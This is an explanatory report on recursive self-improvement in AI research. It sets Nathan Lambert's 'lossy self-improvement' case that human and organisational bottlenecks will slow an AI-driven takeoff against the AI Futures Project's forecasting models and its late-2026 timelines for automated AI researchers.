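# Lossy self-improvement: whether human and organisational bottlenecks will slow AI that builds better AI

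## How AI models are built, and what recursive self-improvement would mean

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could build a better AI system, which would in turn be better at building the next one. For decades this was a thought experiment, but by 2026 it described, at least loosely, part of the daily work of AI companies, whose language models write much of the code behind their successors and run many of the experiments. Some people expect a fast takeoff, meaning a passage from roughly human-level AI research to far superhuman AI in months, or a year or two. Others think some of the gains will be lost along the way. The researcher Nathan Lambert named this view in the March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, which argues that friction in the development process will keep the gains from compounding enough to produce a fast takeoff.

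How much the loop leaks depends on what the work of building a model consists of.

### From an idea to a released model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) starts as a set of proposed changes to the last one, such as a different network design, a new mix of training text, or a more efficient way of doing some calculation. Until recently only people proposed these changes. Now some are proposed by agents, which are language models that can run code and work through a long task without a person prompting every step.

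Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of building AI models into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run and making sense of the results). As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. Claude could also match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people were still much better at choosing the goal. In one project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

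Researchers next test their ideas on small models, because a full training run costs too much to risk on an untested idea. Many ideas fail at this point. Others help a small model but do little for a large one, so the promising ones need further tests at larger sizes. These experiments take a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs. The other 90% went on experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly shape a released product.

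The ideas that survive go into pretraining, the long run that produces the basic network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next fragment in an enormous body of text. Researchers call the remaining error the pretraining loss. It falls fairly predictably as a laboratory adds compute and data, which is a major reason companies keep paying for bigger runs.

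A freshly pretrained network is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Developers fix that with post-training. They train the network on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the high scores.

Finally, the laboratory tests what the model can do and what it might do wrong, and releases it if the results are acceptable. Staff may have the model well before the public does. Once they use it to work on the next model, the output of the development process feeds back into the process.

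### The inputs, and how to count progress

The five inputs to this process are researchers and engineers, data, and three kinds of compute that compete for the same chips. Experiment compute is for trying out ideas, training compute is for the big runs, and inference compute is for running the agents that help with the research.

These inputs have grown fast, but at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the total staff of frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the training compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Almost no public data exist on how much compute laboratories use to run agents for their own research. One of the few clues is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

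A laboratory can get a better model by using more compute or better methods. The usual measure of better methods is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reaching the pretraining loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, or roughly two and a half times less each year. Other estimates vary widely. A common estimate for pretraining methods is a threefold gain in efficiency each year, and one estimate for the whole training process, including post-training, is as high as tenfold.

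Multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and the result is effective compute. Suppose a laboratory trains this year's model with 100 units of compute. Next year it can afford 400 units, and its researchers have meanwhile found methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute is then 400 × 3 = 1,200. The new model should be about as capable as one trained on 1,200 units with the old methods. (This treats a better method as equally helpful at every scale. Some evidence suggests that methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, so the multiplication is an approximation.)

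AI that helps with research acts directly on the 3 in that sum. The 4 depends on money, chips and electricity.

### The simple argument for runaway progress

The argument that this loop will run away is short:

1. AI systems get better at AI research.
2. A laboratory that uses them therefore finds improvements faster.
3. The next system therefore arrives sooner, and is a bigger advance on the last.
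4. That system is better still at AI research, so the argument starts again from step 1, with a stronger AI and less time to wait.

Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026) describes the result as major breakthroughs every few months, then every few weeks, then every few days.

The statistician I. J. Good made the original version of the argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

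Good's machine beats everyone at everything by definition, so it has no weak spot where a human still has to step in. The present argument starts much earlier, from models that are superb at some parts of AI research and mediocre at others, so it needs a further reason to think that the mediocre parts won't slow down the rest.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea in a December 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He uses "recursion" to mean what happens when someone gives an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Designing a better way to store and retrieve memories, for example, looks at first like any other programming task, but an AI whose own memory uses the old method can install the new one in itself and then start the next task with a better memory.

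Yudkowsky compared this with a bond. Someone who spends the interest gets $10 a year, so the total received depends only on time, $y=f(t)$. If they buy more bonds with the interest instead, they get compound growth, because the speed of growth depends on how much has already built up, $\frac{dy}{dt}=f(y)$. Yudkowsky concluded that past technological trends are a poor guide because "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not."

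Yudkowsky thought that some such loops would stall. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) might rewrite itself once to run 50% faster and then be unable to improve further. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could modify some of its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving system should either stall like this or improve explosively within weeks or even hours, because a moderate pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

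In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the post appeared, a reader named Goetz objected that the intuition is convincing only if nothing in the process slows the improvement. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example. Yudkowsky acknowledged that human economies have such brakes, because governments and bureaucracies add paperwork whenever times are good, but argued that an AI would not, because these brakes come from human stupidity and conflicting incentives. That reply assumes an AI working alone on itself, whereas the AI systems of 2026 do their research inside companies, with managers and budgets.

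### The hidden assumption

The four-step argument holds only if the full gain from each step carries over to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this condition in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

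Small differences in how much each generation of AI improves the next can determine whether progress levels off or accelerates. Suppose the first generation adds 10 points to the next one's research ability. If each later generation adds four-fifths as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never passes 50. If each adds a tenth more than the one before, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and keep growing. Yudkowsky made the same point with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies down if each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average but grows if each releases 1.0006.

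The effective-compute example shows how a gain can shrink on the way through. Suppose AI doubles the speed at which the laboratory finds better methods. It then makes two years' worth of discoveries in one, so algorithmic efficiency rises ninefold instead of threefold, and effective compute reaches 3,600 instead of 1,200. That looks like a tripling. But measured capability has tended to rise by equal steps for each equal multiplication of compute, and on that scale a 36-fold increase is only about 44% more progress than a 12-fold one. Research got twice as fast, and the models improved less than one and a half times as fast. (And this takes the doubling for granted. Agents that write code twice as quickly may still have to wait for experiments to finish.)

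The simple argument can also fail because each trip around the loop takes time. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls this the generation time. If the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, then 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on add up to 24 months, so in theory an endless series of ever better AIs fits into two years. But real generations can't shrink to nothing, and Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress, if it comes, to end around the point where the loop can't get any shorter.

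These points mean that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism directly. They argue that even machines that design better machines need not produce an explosion if new ideas keep getting harder to find or some other input runs short.

### One term, several meanings

Disagreements about whether recursive self-improvement is happening often come from different definitions of the term. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told *TIME* in early 2026 that "in the broadest sense" it is already "a present phenomenon". In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research. Little had changed by the following month, when Anthropic reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not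 there yet".

Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguish three senses of "recursive self-improvement". Some people mean any feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models, while others mean fully autonomous development. Lambert and others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Ord deliberately includes every kind of loop, even those where humans do nearly all the work and the gains soon stop.

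Full autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. A laboratory could hand every task to AI and still see progress slow because the remaining ideas are so hard to find. Or humans could keep choosing the research directions while AI speeds up everything else so much that each generation arrives faster than the last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a related distinction between a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

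From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in Lambert's strict sense, which requires that models keep producing better models in a closed loop, that each round bring a larger improvement than the last, and that the loop continue without losing efficiency.

The last condition is demanding, but finding losses doesn't settle whether a fast takeoff will happen. A loop can lose something in every cycle and still speed up if enough of the gain carries over to the next. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask instead whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, that is, whether AI progress would keep getting faster even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

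## Lambert's case that self-improvement will be lossy

To argue against a fast takeoff, Lambert has to show that the losses are big enough to matter. He relies mostly on his experience of building language models and uses very little mathematics.

He has a doctorate from Berkeley, where he worked on robotics and reinforcement learning. According to AI Engineer's profile *Nathan Lambert*, he later led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI and helped develop Tülu 3 and Olmo, two sets of open language models. He now runs a new post-training non-profit called Trillium Labs.

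Post-training has become a much bigger part of the field while Lambert has worked on it. The slides for his November 2026 talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, include an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute grew from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. But he has done this work outside the companies with the strongest models. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), he discussed what those companies might be measuring and said, "We don't have this internal information."

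### What the loop would have to do

In his March 2026 essay on Interconnects, Lambert says recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a closed loop, self-amplification and no loss of efficiency. He counts efficiency as lost if added friction turns the exponential into an early sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens).

Lambert claims that "friction breaks down all the core assumptions of RSI". If a person has to approve each large experiment, the loop isn't closed. If a new model is better at programming puzzles but no better at designing its successor, the loop doesn't amplify itself. If a thousand agents keep proposing the same idea, the loop loses efficiency.

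These failures don't all count equally against a fast takeoff, though. Wasted work and human approval slow the loop, but friction rules out a takeoff only if it stops the loop from amplifying itself.

### Automatable research is too narrow

Lambert's first argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents do well at research when they have a single number to improve.
2. Improving that number doesn't reliably produce a model that people find more useful, let alone one that is better at building models.
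3. The best researchers make many ideas work together at large scale while watching many measures at once, which is a different skill.
4. So agents will speed up the measurable parts of AI research without taking over the part that top researchers are valued for.

His example of the first step is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments directly on GPUs (the chips used to train models) to lower a model's test loss. Lambert accepts that this works but doubts how much it helps. Scaling laws describe how loss falls predictably with more compute, but they don't guarantee that the better model will be more valuable to anyone. He thinks reinforcement learning is a better case for automation because developers can use most training tasks directly as tests. Still, he calls it a big leap from getting better at some tasks to getting better at designing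 experiments.

Lambert's April 2025 Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, has a good example of the kind of research he has in mind. While building Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic data for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert called this "a lucky find" and said that no one could have reached it by incremental improvement. An agent told to raise the mathematics score would have had little reason to try that data. But an agent that can cheaply try thousands of unpromising datasets is much more likely to make such a find than a person who can try ten, so the example doesn't clearly favour his side.

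The March essay also discusses PostTrainBench, a benchmark of how well agents can post-train an open model. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model on tasks outside the training set. He predicted that progress on the benchmark would rapidly become distorted. Import AI (2026) reported that by August an automated researcher built by the startup Intology had beaten the human baseline, using a huge amount of compute. This doesn't refute Lambert, because he expected scores to rise without meaning very much, but it is hard to test that prediction using the scores alone.

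Lambert also cites the history of AutoML, a field that used statistical search to find better network designs and settings. It drew great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers any time soon. I think the comparison is weaker than he suggests.

 AutoML systems searched among options that people had written down beforehand, whereas an agent can read papers and write new code.

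### More agents, less from each

A laboratory may soon have what Lambert calls 10,000 remote workers in a datacentre, but he thinks it will be nearly impossible to put them all to work on one problem. This is because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, so most of the extra agents repeat work. Somebody also has to hand out the tasks and judge the results.

Lambert considers how much a single researcher gains as AI takes on more of the work. Going from handwritten code to autocomplete is a large gain, as is going from autocomplete to an agent that works alone, or from one agent to three or four. Only a few people get still more done with 30 or 40 agents to direct each day, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day.

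The obvious remedy is to have a model hand out the tasks. Lambert predicts in a single sentence that the models will soon run into this problem too. A lot depends on this prediction, but he offers little support for it beyond the similarity of the copies.

He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. Suppose that agents can share out a fraction $p$ of a project and that the rest has to happen one step at a time. With $N$ agents, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

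$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}$$

If $p$ is 0.9, ten agents make the project about 5.3 times faster, a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, and ten thousand make it just under 10 times faster. The speedup can't exceed 10 however many agents are added, because a tenth of the work still takes as long as before. In Lambert's version, that tenth consists of the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

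However, $p$ is a constant in the law. If better models cut the sequential work from 10% of the project to 5%, the maximum speedup doubles from 10x to 20x.

### People decide who gets the compute

Lambert's remaining source of friction is money. AI companies raise capital, turn the compute it buys into revenue, and repeat the cycle, all while spending enormous sums on research. With so much at stake, people will always fight over who gets resources and which projects to bet on. Research leaders oversee both the researchers and the AIs, so a person still has to approve the budget of even a brilliant model.

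He expects early AI-led improvements to be local and to use less than $1 million of resources a day. He thinks companies are unlikely to give models billions of dollars of compute to run experiments from start to finish on their own. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Lambert had made a similar point about people, saying of competition between AI companies that "so much of this is bottlenecked by human effort and the culture of organizations".

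Lambert writes in the March essay that this friction will never go away, but that it "isn't a substantial friction" and on its own would have only a very minor effect on the rate of improvement. He raises it mainly for readers who worry about losing control of AI.

### Two stages and no clear third

Lambert expects AI to take over the work in stages. Engineering comes first, and he says models are already helping people deploy complex infrastructure faster and keep GPUs busier. He describes the gains as fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experimentation. A laboratory that doubles the number of experiments it can run keeps that gain, but the number won't double again by itself.

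Models next move from writing kernels (low-level programs that run on GPUs) to routine model research, in which they choose network designs and training settings and run minor experiments themselves.

After that, Lambert sees no simple next step. Further acceleration would require getting thousands of agents to work together or models to make more original discoveries, comparable to inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more compute on a problem before it answers. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at hill-climbing, or raising a score through many small improvements, but doubts that this will produce new kinds of AI, such as models that keep learning after release.

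Lambert therefore expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but he doesn't specify how he would measure it. A straight line on a capability index is compatible with exponential growth in effective compute. If he means that kind of index, he is predicting that the existing trend will roughly continue.

Lambert gave a clearer version six months later in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), where he describes AI assistance as closer to "a tool to sustain progress in the face of exponential costs". If each equal step in capability needs several times as much compute as the last, a laboratory has to keep becoming more productive just to improve its models at the same rate. AI could therefore make researchers far more productive without making the models improve any faster. This is probably the strongest form of his case, because it doesn't require AI to be bad at research.

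### How much rests on research taste

Lambert accepts much of the opposing case. He thinks that models are already central to AI development and that "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" will come within a few years. He expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. He also allows that progress could soon produce what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. When a reader in the Interconnects comments asked when AGI would arrive, Lambert replied that by his own definition it mostly already had.

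If the politics of compute is only a minor friction, Lambert's case rests mostly on narrow automation and the limits on parallel agents. These two frictions are linked, because both depend largely on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the resources. A model with excellent taste could weaken both at once, since it could choose what to optimise and assign sensible tasks to thousands of other models.

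The time that experiments take may be the hardest of Lambert's limits for a cleverer model to remove, although he mentions it only in a parenthesis in March. A model with good taste would waste fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for the useful ones to finish.

One reader asked whether the friction in the Amdahl's law analogy was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Lambert's essays suggest different answers for different frictions. He treats human control of resources as permanent, but he expects the era of lossy self-improvement to last "a few years", which leaves open what happens afterwards. By September he accepted that designing and testing experiments could soon be ten times faster. He thought forming hypotheses and building intuition would not speed up that much, because so much of science is communicating with colleagues and people will get only slightly better at understanding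 things. This limit applies for as long as people have to be involved in the research.

Another reader argued that models would soon generate their own useful training data, and that this would defeat the argument from complexity. Lambert replied that models were "quite awful" at making data, though good at getting the most out of existing data. The reader answered that mathematics was an exception. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

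### The complexity brake

Lambert also relies on a more general idea from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen's "complexity brake" is the claim that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more.

Lambert's evidence for it is poor. He quotes the same passage from Wikipedia's page on the technological singularity in both April 2025 and March 2026. The passage cites a study in which the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. It also refers to Joseph Tainter's book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, and ends with the claim that growing complexity leads to a "general systems collapse".

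Patents per person are a bad measure of how fast technology advances. If a population quadruples while its patents per person halve, its inventors still produce twice as many patents as before. The count also depends on patent law and on how many companies keep their inventions secret, and it gives a trivial gadget the same weight as the transistor. Even a perfect measure of human inventiveness would not show what happens when a company can add researchers by running more copies of a model, which is the main point in dispute. In 2025 Lambert warned that the passage "may be a bit of an extreme case to tell a story", but he left the warning out in 2026.

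Lambert makes a better argument from his own field, which is that the more parts a system has, the less difference a change to any one of them makes. He points out that GPT-4 was a single network that answered every query, whereas by 2025 ChatGPT also needed search, code execution and memory. Post-training has become more complicated too. His Cornell slides show a three-stage recipe in 2022, while a 2026 recipe trains many specialist models and then combines them into one.

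So the work has become more complex, but models improved a great deal over the same years. This complexity can prevent a takeoff only if the difficulty grows faster than the help AI provides, and we can't tell whether it does from a list of ever longer recipes.

### Is "lossy" the right word?

Several readers disliked Lambert's term, "lossy self-improvement". One had expected an essay about self-improvement that raises performance on one objective while lowering it on others. This reader thought Lambert had mostly described structural bottlenecks, so his real thesis was that recursive self-improvement can't happen. Another complained that "lossy" already has a meaning in information theory, unrelated to the essay. Lambert replied that he had spent a while looking for a better term, and that without one the idea "won't catch on as a story people tell".

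There is more to the complaint than vocabulary. If four-fifths of every gain gets through to the next generation, then doubling the gain doubles what gets through. If the whole process is waiting for one slow experiment, making everything else twice as fast achieves nothing until the experiment ends. Lambert's essay contains both sorts of friction under one name. (It also contains the sort that the first reader was expecting, since post-training that improves a model on its target tasks can make it worse at others.)

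### From April 2025 to December 2026

Lambert still rejects a fast takeoff, as he did in 2025, but he now expects AI to do much more of the research. In an April 2025 essay, he responded to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI speeds up AI research first twofold and eventually a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert called this very unlikely. He predicted a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, and thought one could even argue that research was slowing down.

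He also suggested checking the share of compute that companies use for research. If extra research compute brought extremely rapid progress, companies would care much less about serving customers, so a falling share would be a sign that he was right. The SemiAnalysis figures are only a rough guide because they cover training, which is not the same as research. Pretraining and post-training together fell from 72% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute in early 2024 to an estimated 62% in late 2026. That is a modest move in the direction he expected, but the period began a year before his prediction.

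By September 2026 Lambert gave more weight to the politics of resources. In March he had said this friction was not "substantial", but he now called it "a major factor in building strong LLMs", and one that AI could do much less to speed up. He doesn't explain the change. He adds a new worry that laboratories planning to sell shares to the public may be unable to keep spending a constant portion of their growing compute on internal research. This concerns the supply of compute more than office politics, and it makes the friction look much more serious.

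In the same essay, Lambert endorses a forecast by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expects no superintelligence within eight years but progress so fast that people with short timelines will seem to have been right. Lambert suspects that the growing alarm inside AI companies comes mostly from an anxious culture and from working alongside thousands of agents, but allows that insiders may have seen something frightening that outsiders haven't. He says foundational breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind.

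Lambert was also surprised by a podcast in which the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill discussed the state of the art. He agreed with most of the technical discussion, but their forecasts differed widely. Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. O'Neill expected this to take five to ten years, because researchers would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next.

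Lambert conceded more in October. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he writes that models will be superhuman at GPU engineering within a few years, and that automating pretraining research in two to three years "feels reasonable", at least for choosing network designs and data for the current class of models. He also expects the effective cost of model intelligence to fall almost exponentially, perhaps faster than it has so far.

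This is harder to reconcile with linear progress. A laboratory that gets more from each chip can put the savings into training a stronger model or running more experiments. Lambert argues that the easy efficiency gains will run out within a few years, as software approaches the limits of what a GPU can do. Designing chips and models together could bring further large gains, but more slowly. Progress would then be rapid for the next few years before levelling off, following the sigmoid in his March essay. The limit he describes is on efficiency, and he still relies on people for better ideas. In a piece about benchmarks later that month, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Interconnects*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

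Lambert ended his Cornell talk in November by discussing RSI, including which of his own projects AI could nearly automate, according to *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026). On 2 December he returned to the subject with his co-host Florian Brand in *Podcast #21* (2026), which has a segment on PostTrainBench and "RSI limits". Its title also mentions predictions for 2027.

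## The case for a fast takeoff

The most detailed case for a fast takeoff comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. Its members accept that AI research has bottlenecks but disagree with Lambert about their size. They have built a mathematical model that quantifies several of them.

In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group behind it published a more careful model in December 2025, explained in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Only some of the model's settings come from data. The rest are intuitive guesses, which readers can replace with their own on the group's website.

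### Coding first, then research taste

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The group originally predicted its arrival from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The group extended the trend, guessed the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and adjusted the date for changes in how fast compute and staff grow and for the help AI gives along the way.

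The forecast depends heavily on the guess about the required horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his estimate of that horizon (at 80% success) from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He thought horizons were doubling about every four months, so this change alone brought the forecast date forward by roughly six months.

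In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the work of a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

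$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 4 moves the date to about September 2027, and starting from 1.2 moves it to about May 2029. So if the doubling time is right, this disagreement about how useful AI is today changes the date by less than two years.

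Writing code faster helps a laboratory run the experiments it has already thought of, but it needs research taste to choose better experiments and learn more from each. The model's second stage therefore tracks AI's research taste until it matches that of the best human researcher. The group calls an AI at this level a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

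Lambert thinks research taste will keep people at the centre of the work. The AI Futures Model instead treats taste as one more skill that improves as effective compute grows. The group behind the model used the speed at which AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures to estimate how quickly taste improves. This method has a weakness, though it is hard to think of a better one. Skills with good measures are the ones developers find easiest to train, and nobody has a good measure of research taste.

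### Letting the research feed back

The third stage begins once AI has taken over AI research. The group tracks three further milestones:

- A Superintelligent AI Researcher exceeds a company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

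Better AI researchers find better methods, which raise effective compute, which improves the research taste of the next AI researchers. This process speeds up only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If better taste alone keeps it accelerating, without extra compute or further gains in coding, the group calls it a "taste-only singularity".

The group measures this with $b$, the time one doubling of AI's research speedup takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If $b$ is 0.7, about the value in the AI 2027 model, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings fit into 20 months. If $b$ is 1.2, the next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before.

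The settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a median value of 1.2 in December 2025. At this central estimate from a leading fast-takeoff model, better taste would not sustain acceleration by itself. It did so in 38% of the simulations. In the rest, growing compute and better coding could still lead to superintelligence. Of all the simulations, 17% were at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

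Lifland also adjusted the results for factors the model leaves out, such as AI speeding up chip design and production. With these adjustments, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to ASI within a year (up from 26%) and a 60% chance within three years (up from 43%).

### The bottlenecks already in the model

The December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did. With median settings and the faster of the old model's two versions, the difference was five years, which the group broke down by cause.

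About two of those years came from modelling a smaller AI speedup to research before AI could automate all coding. The old model was unintentionally built so that AI which doubled the speed of research would also permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. That can't be right if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Another year came from including experiment compute, which was missing from the old model. Slower growth in total compute and staff added a year, and so did new estimates for other settings, mainly those for time horizons.

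In August 2026 the group also accounted for the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before it can benefit from many of its researchers' improvements. This made a very fast takeoff less likely in the group's estimate.

So the group's forecasts already include several of Lambert's frictions. Limited experiment compute plays much the same role as the sequential work in his Amdahl's law example, and the rising difficulty of finding ideas is a more careful version of the complexity brake. But the forecasts largely leave out the politics of compute. The August forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, which a company may not do if its managers are fighting over chips.

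### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the group new evidence in early November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%. On this measure, events were five months ahead of AI 2027.

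The group published new forecasts on 10 November. All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and the others had expected it later.

They used six methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive. One relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

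| Method | What it does | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends an exponential trend in how much faster staff say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growth in how much extra research speed comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
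| Davidson's toy model | Simulates a takeoff driven only by better software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Two methods each give two dates. The date from the research taste method depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December if staff have reported their labour uplift accurately, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, so that all the speedup has come since.

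The simplest methods are probably the most persuasive part of the update. The research-taste method and the extrapolations of labour uplift and automation levels all leave out any further acceleration from automation, yet they still give dates in 2027 or 2028. Someone who doubts that the feedback loop will strengthen therefore has to explain why the existing trends will slow down, or why they won't lead to a SAR.

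The methods agree fairly well, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Much of the work rests on METR's estimate for one company and on Anthropic's reports about its own research. If those figures are badly wrong, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The date from researcher Tom Davidson's toy model also holds only if software improvements alone can sustain acceleration, which is one of the main points in dispute.

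The filtered model gives the earliest date, and it should probably get less weight than the others. Filtering keeps only the small share of simulations that had unusually aggressive settings, which is reasonable if the 1.7 is accurate. But METR would not have been surprised by any total speedup from 1.3 to 3, and a forecaster who had given the result less than a 4% chance should doubt the measurement as well as the model. The date moves later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's effect then grows more slowly.

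Another reason for doubt is that, in the typical filtered simulation, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that people were still much better than Claude at choosing research goals.

The group published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It had some possible explanations for why its model had been wrong but hadn't settled on one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group was right to shorten its timelines, but still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worries that some people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility.

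### Cotra's compounding argument

A SAR could arrive soon without a fast takeoff following. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Experiment compute could still become a bottleneck later.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, gives a simple argument for expecting a fast takeoff. She first argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold, because their labour is only one of the inputs to progress.

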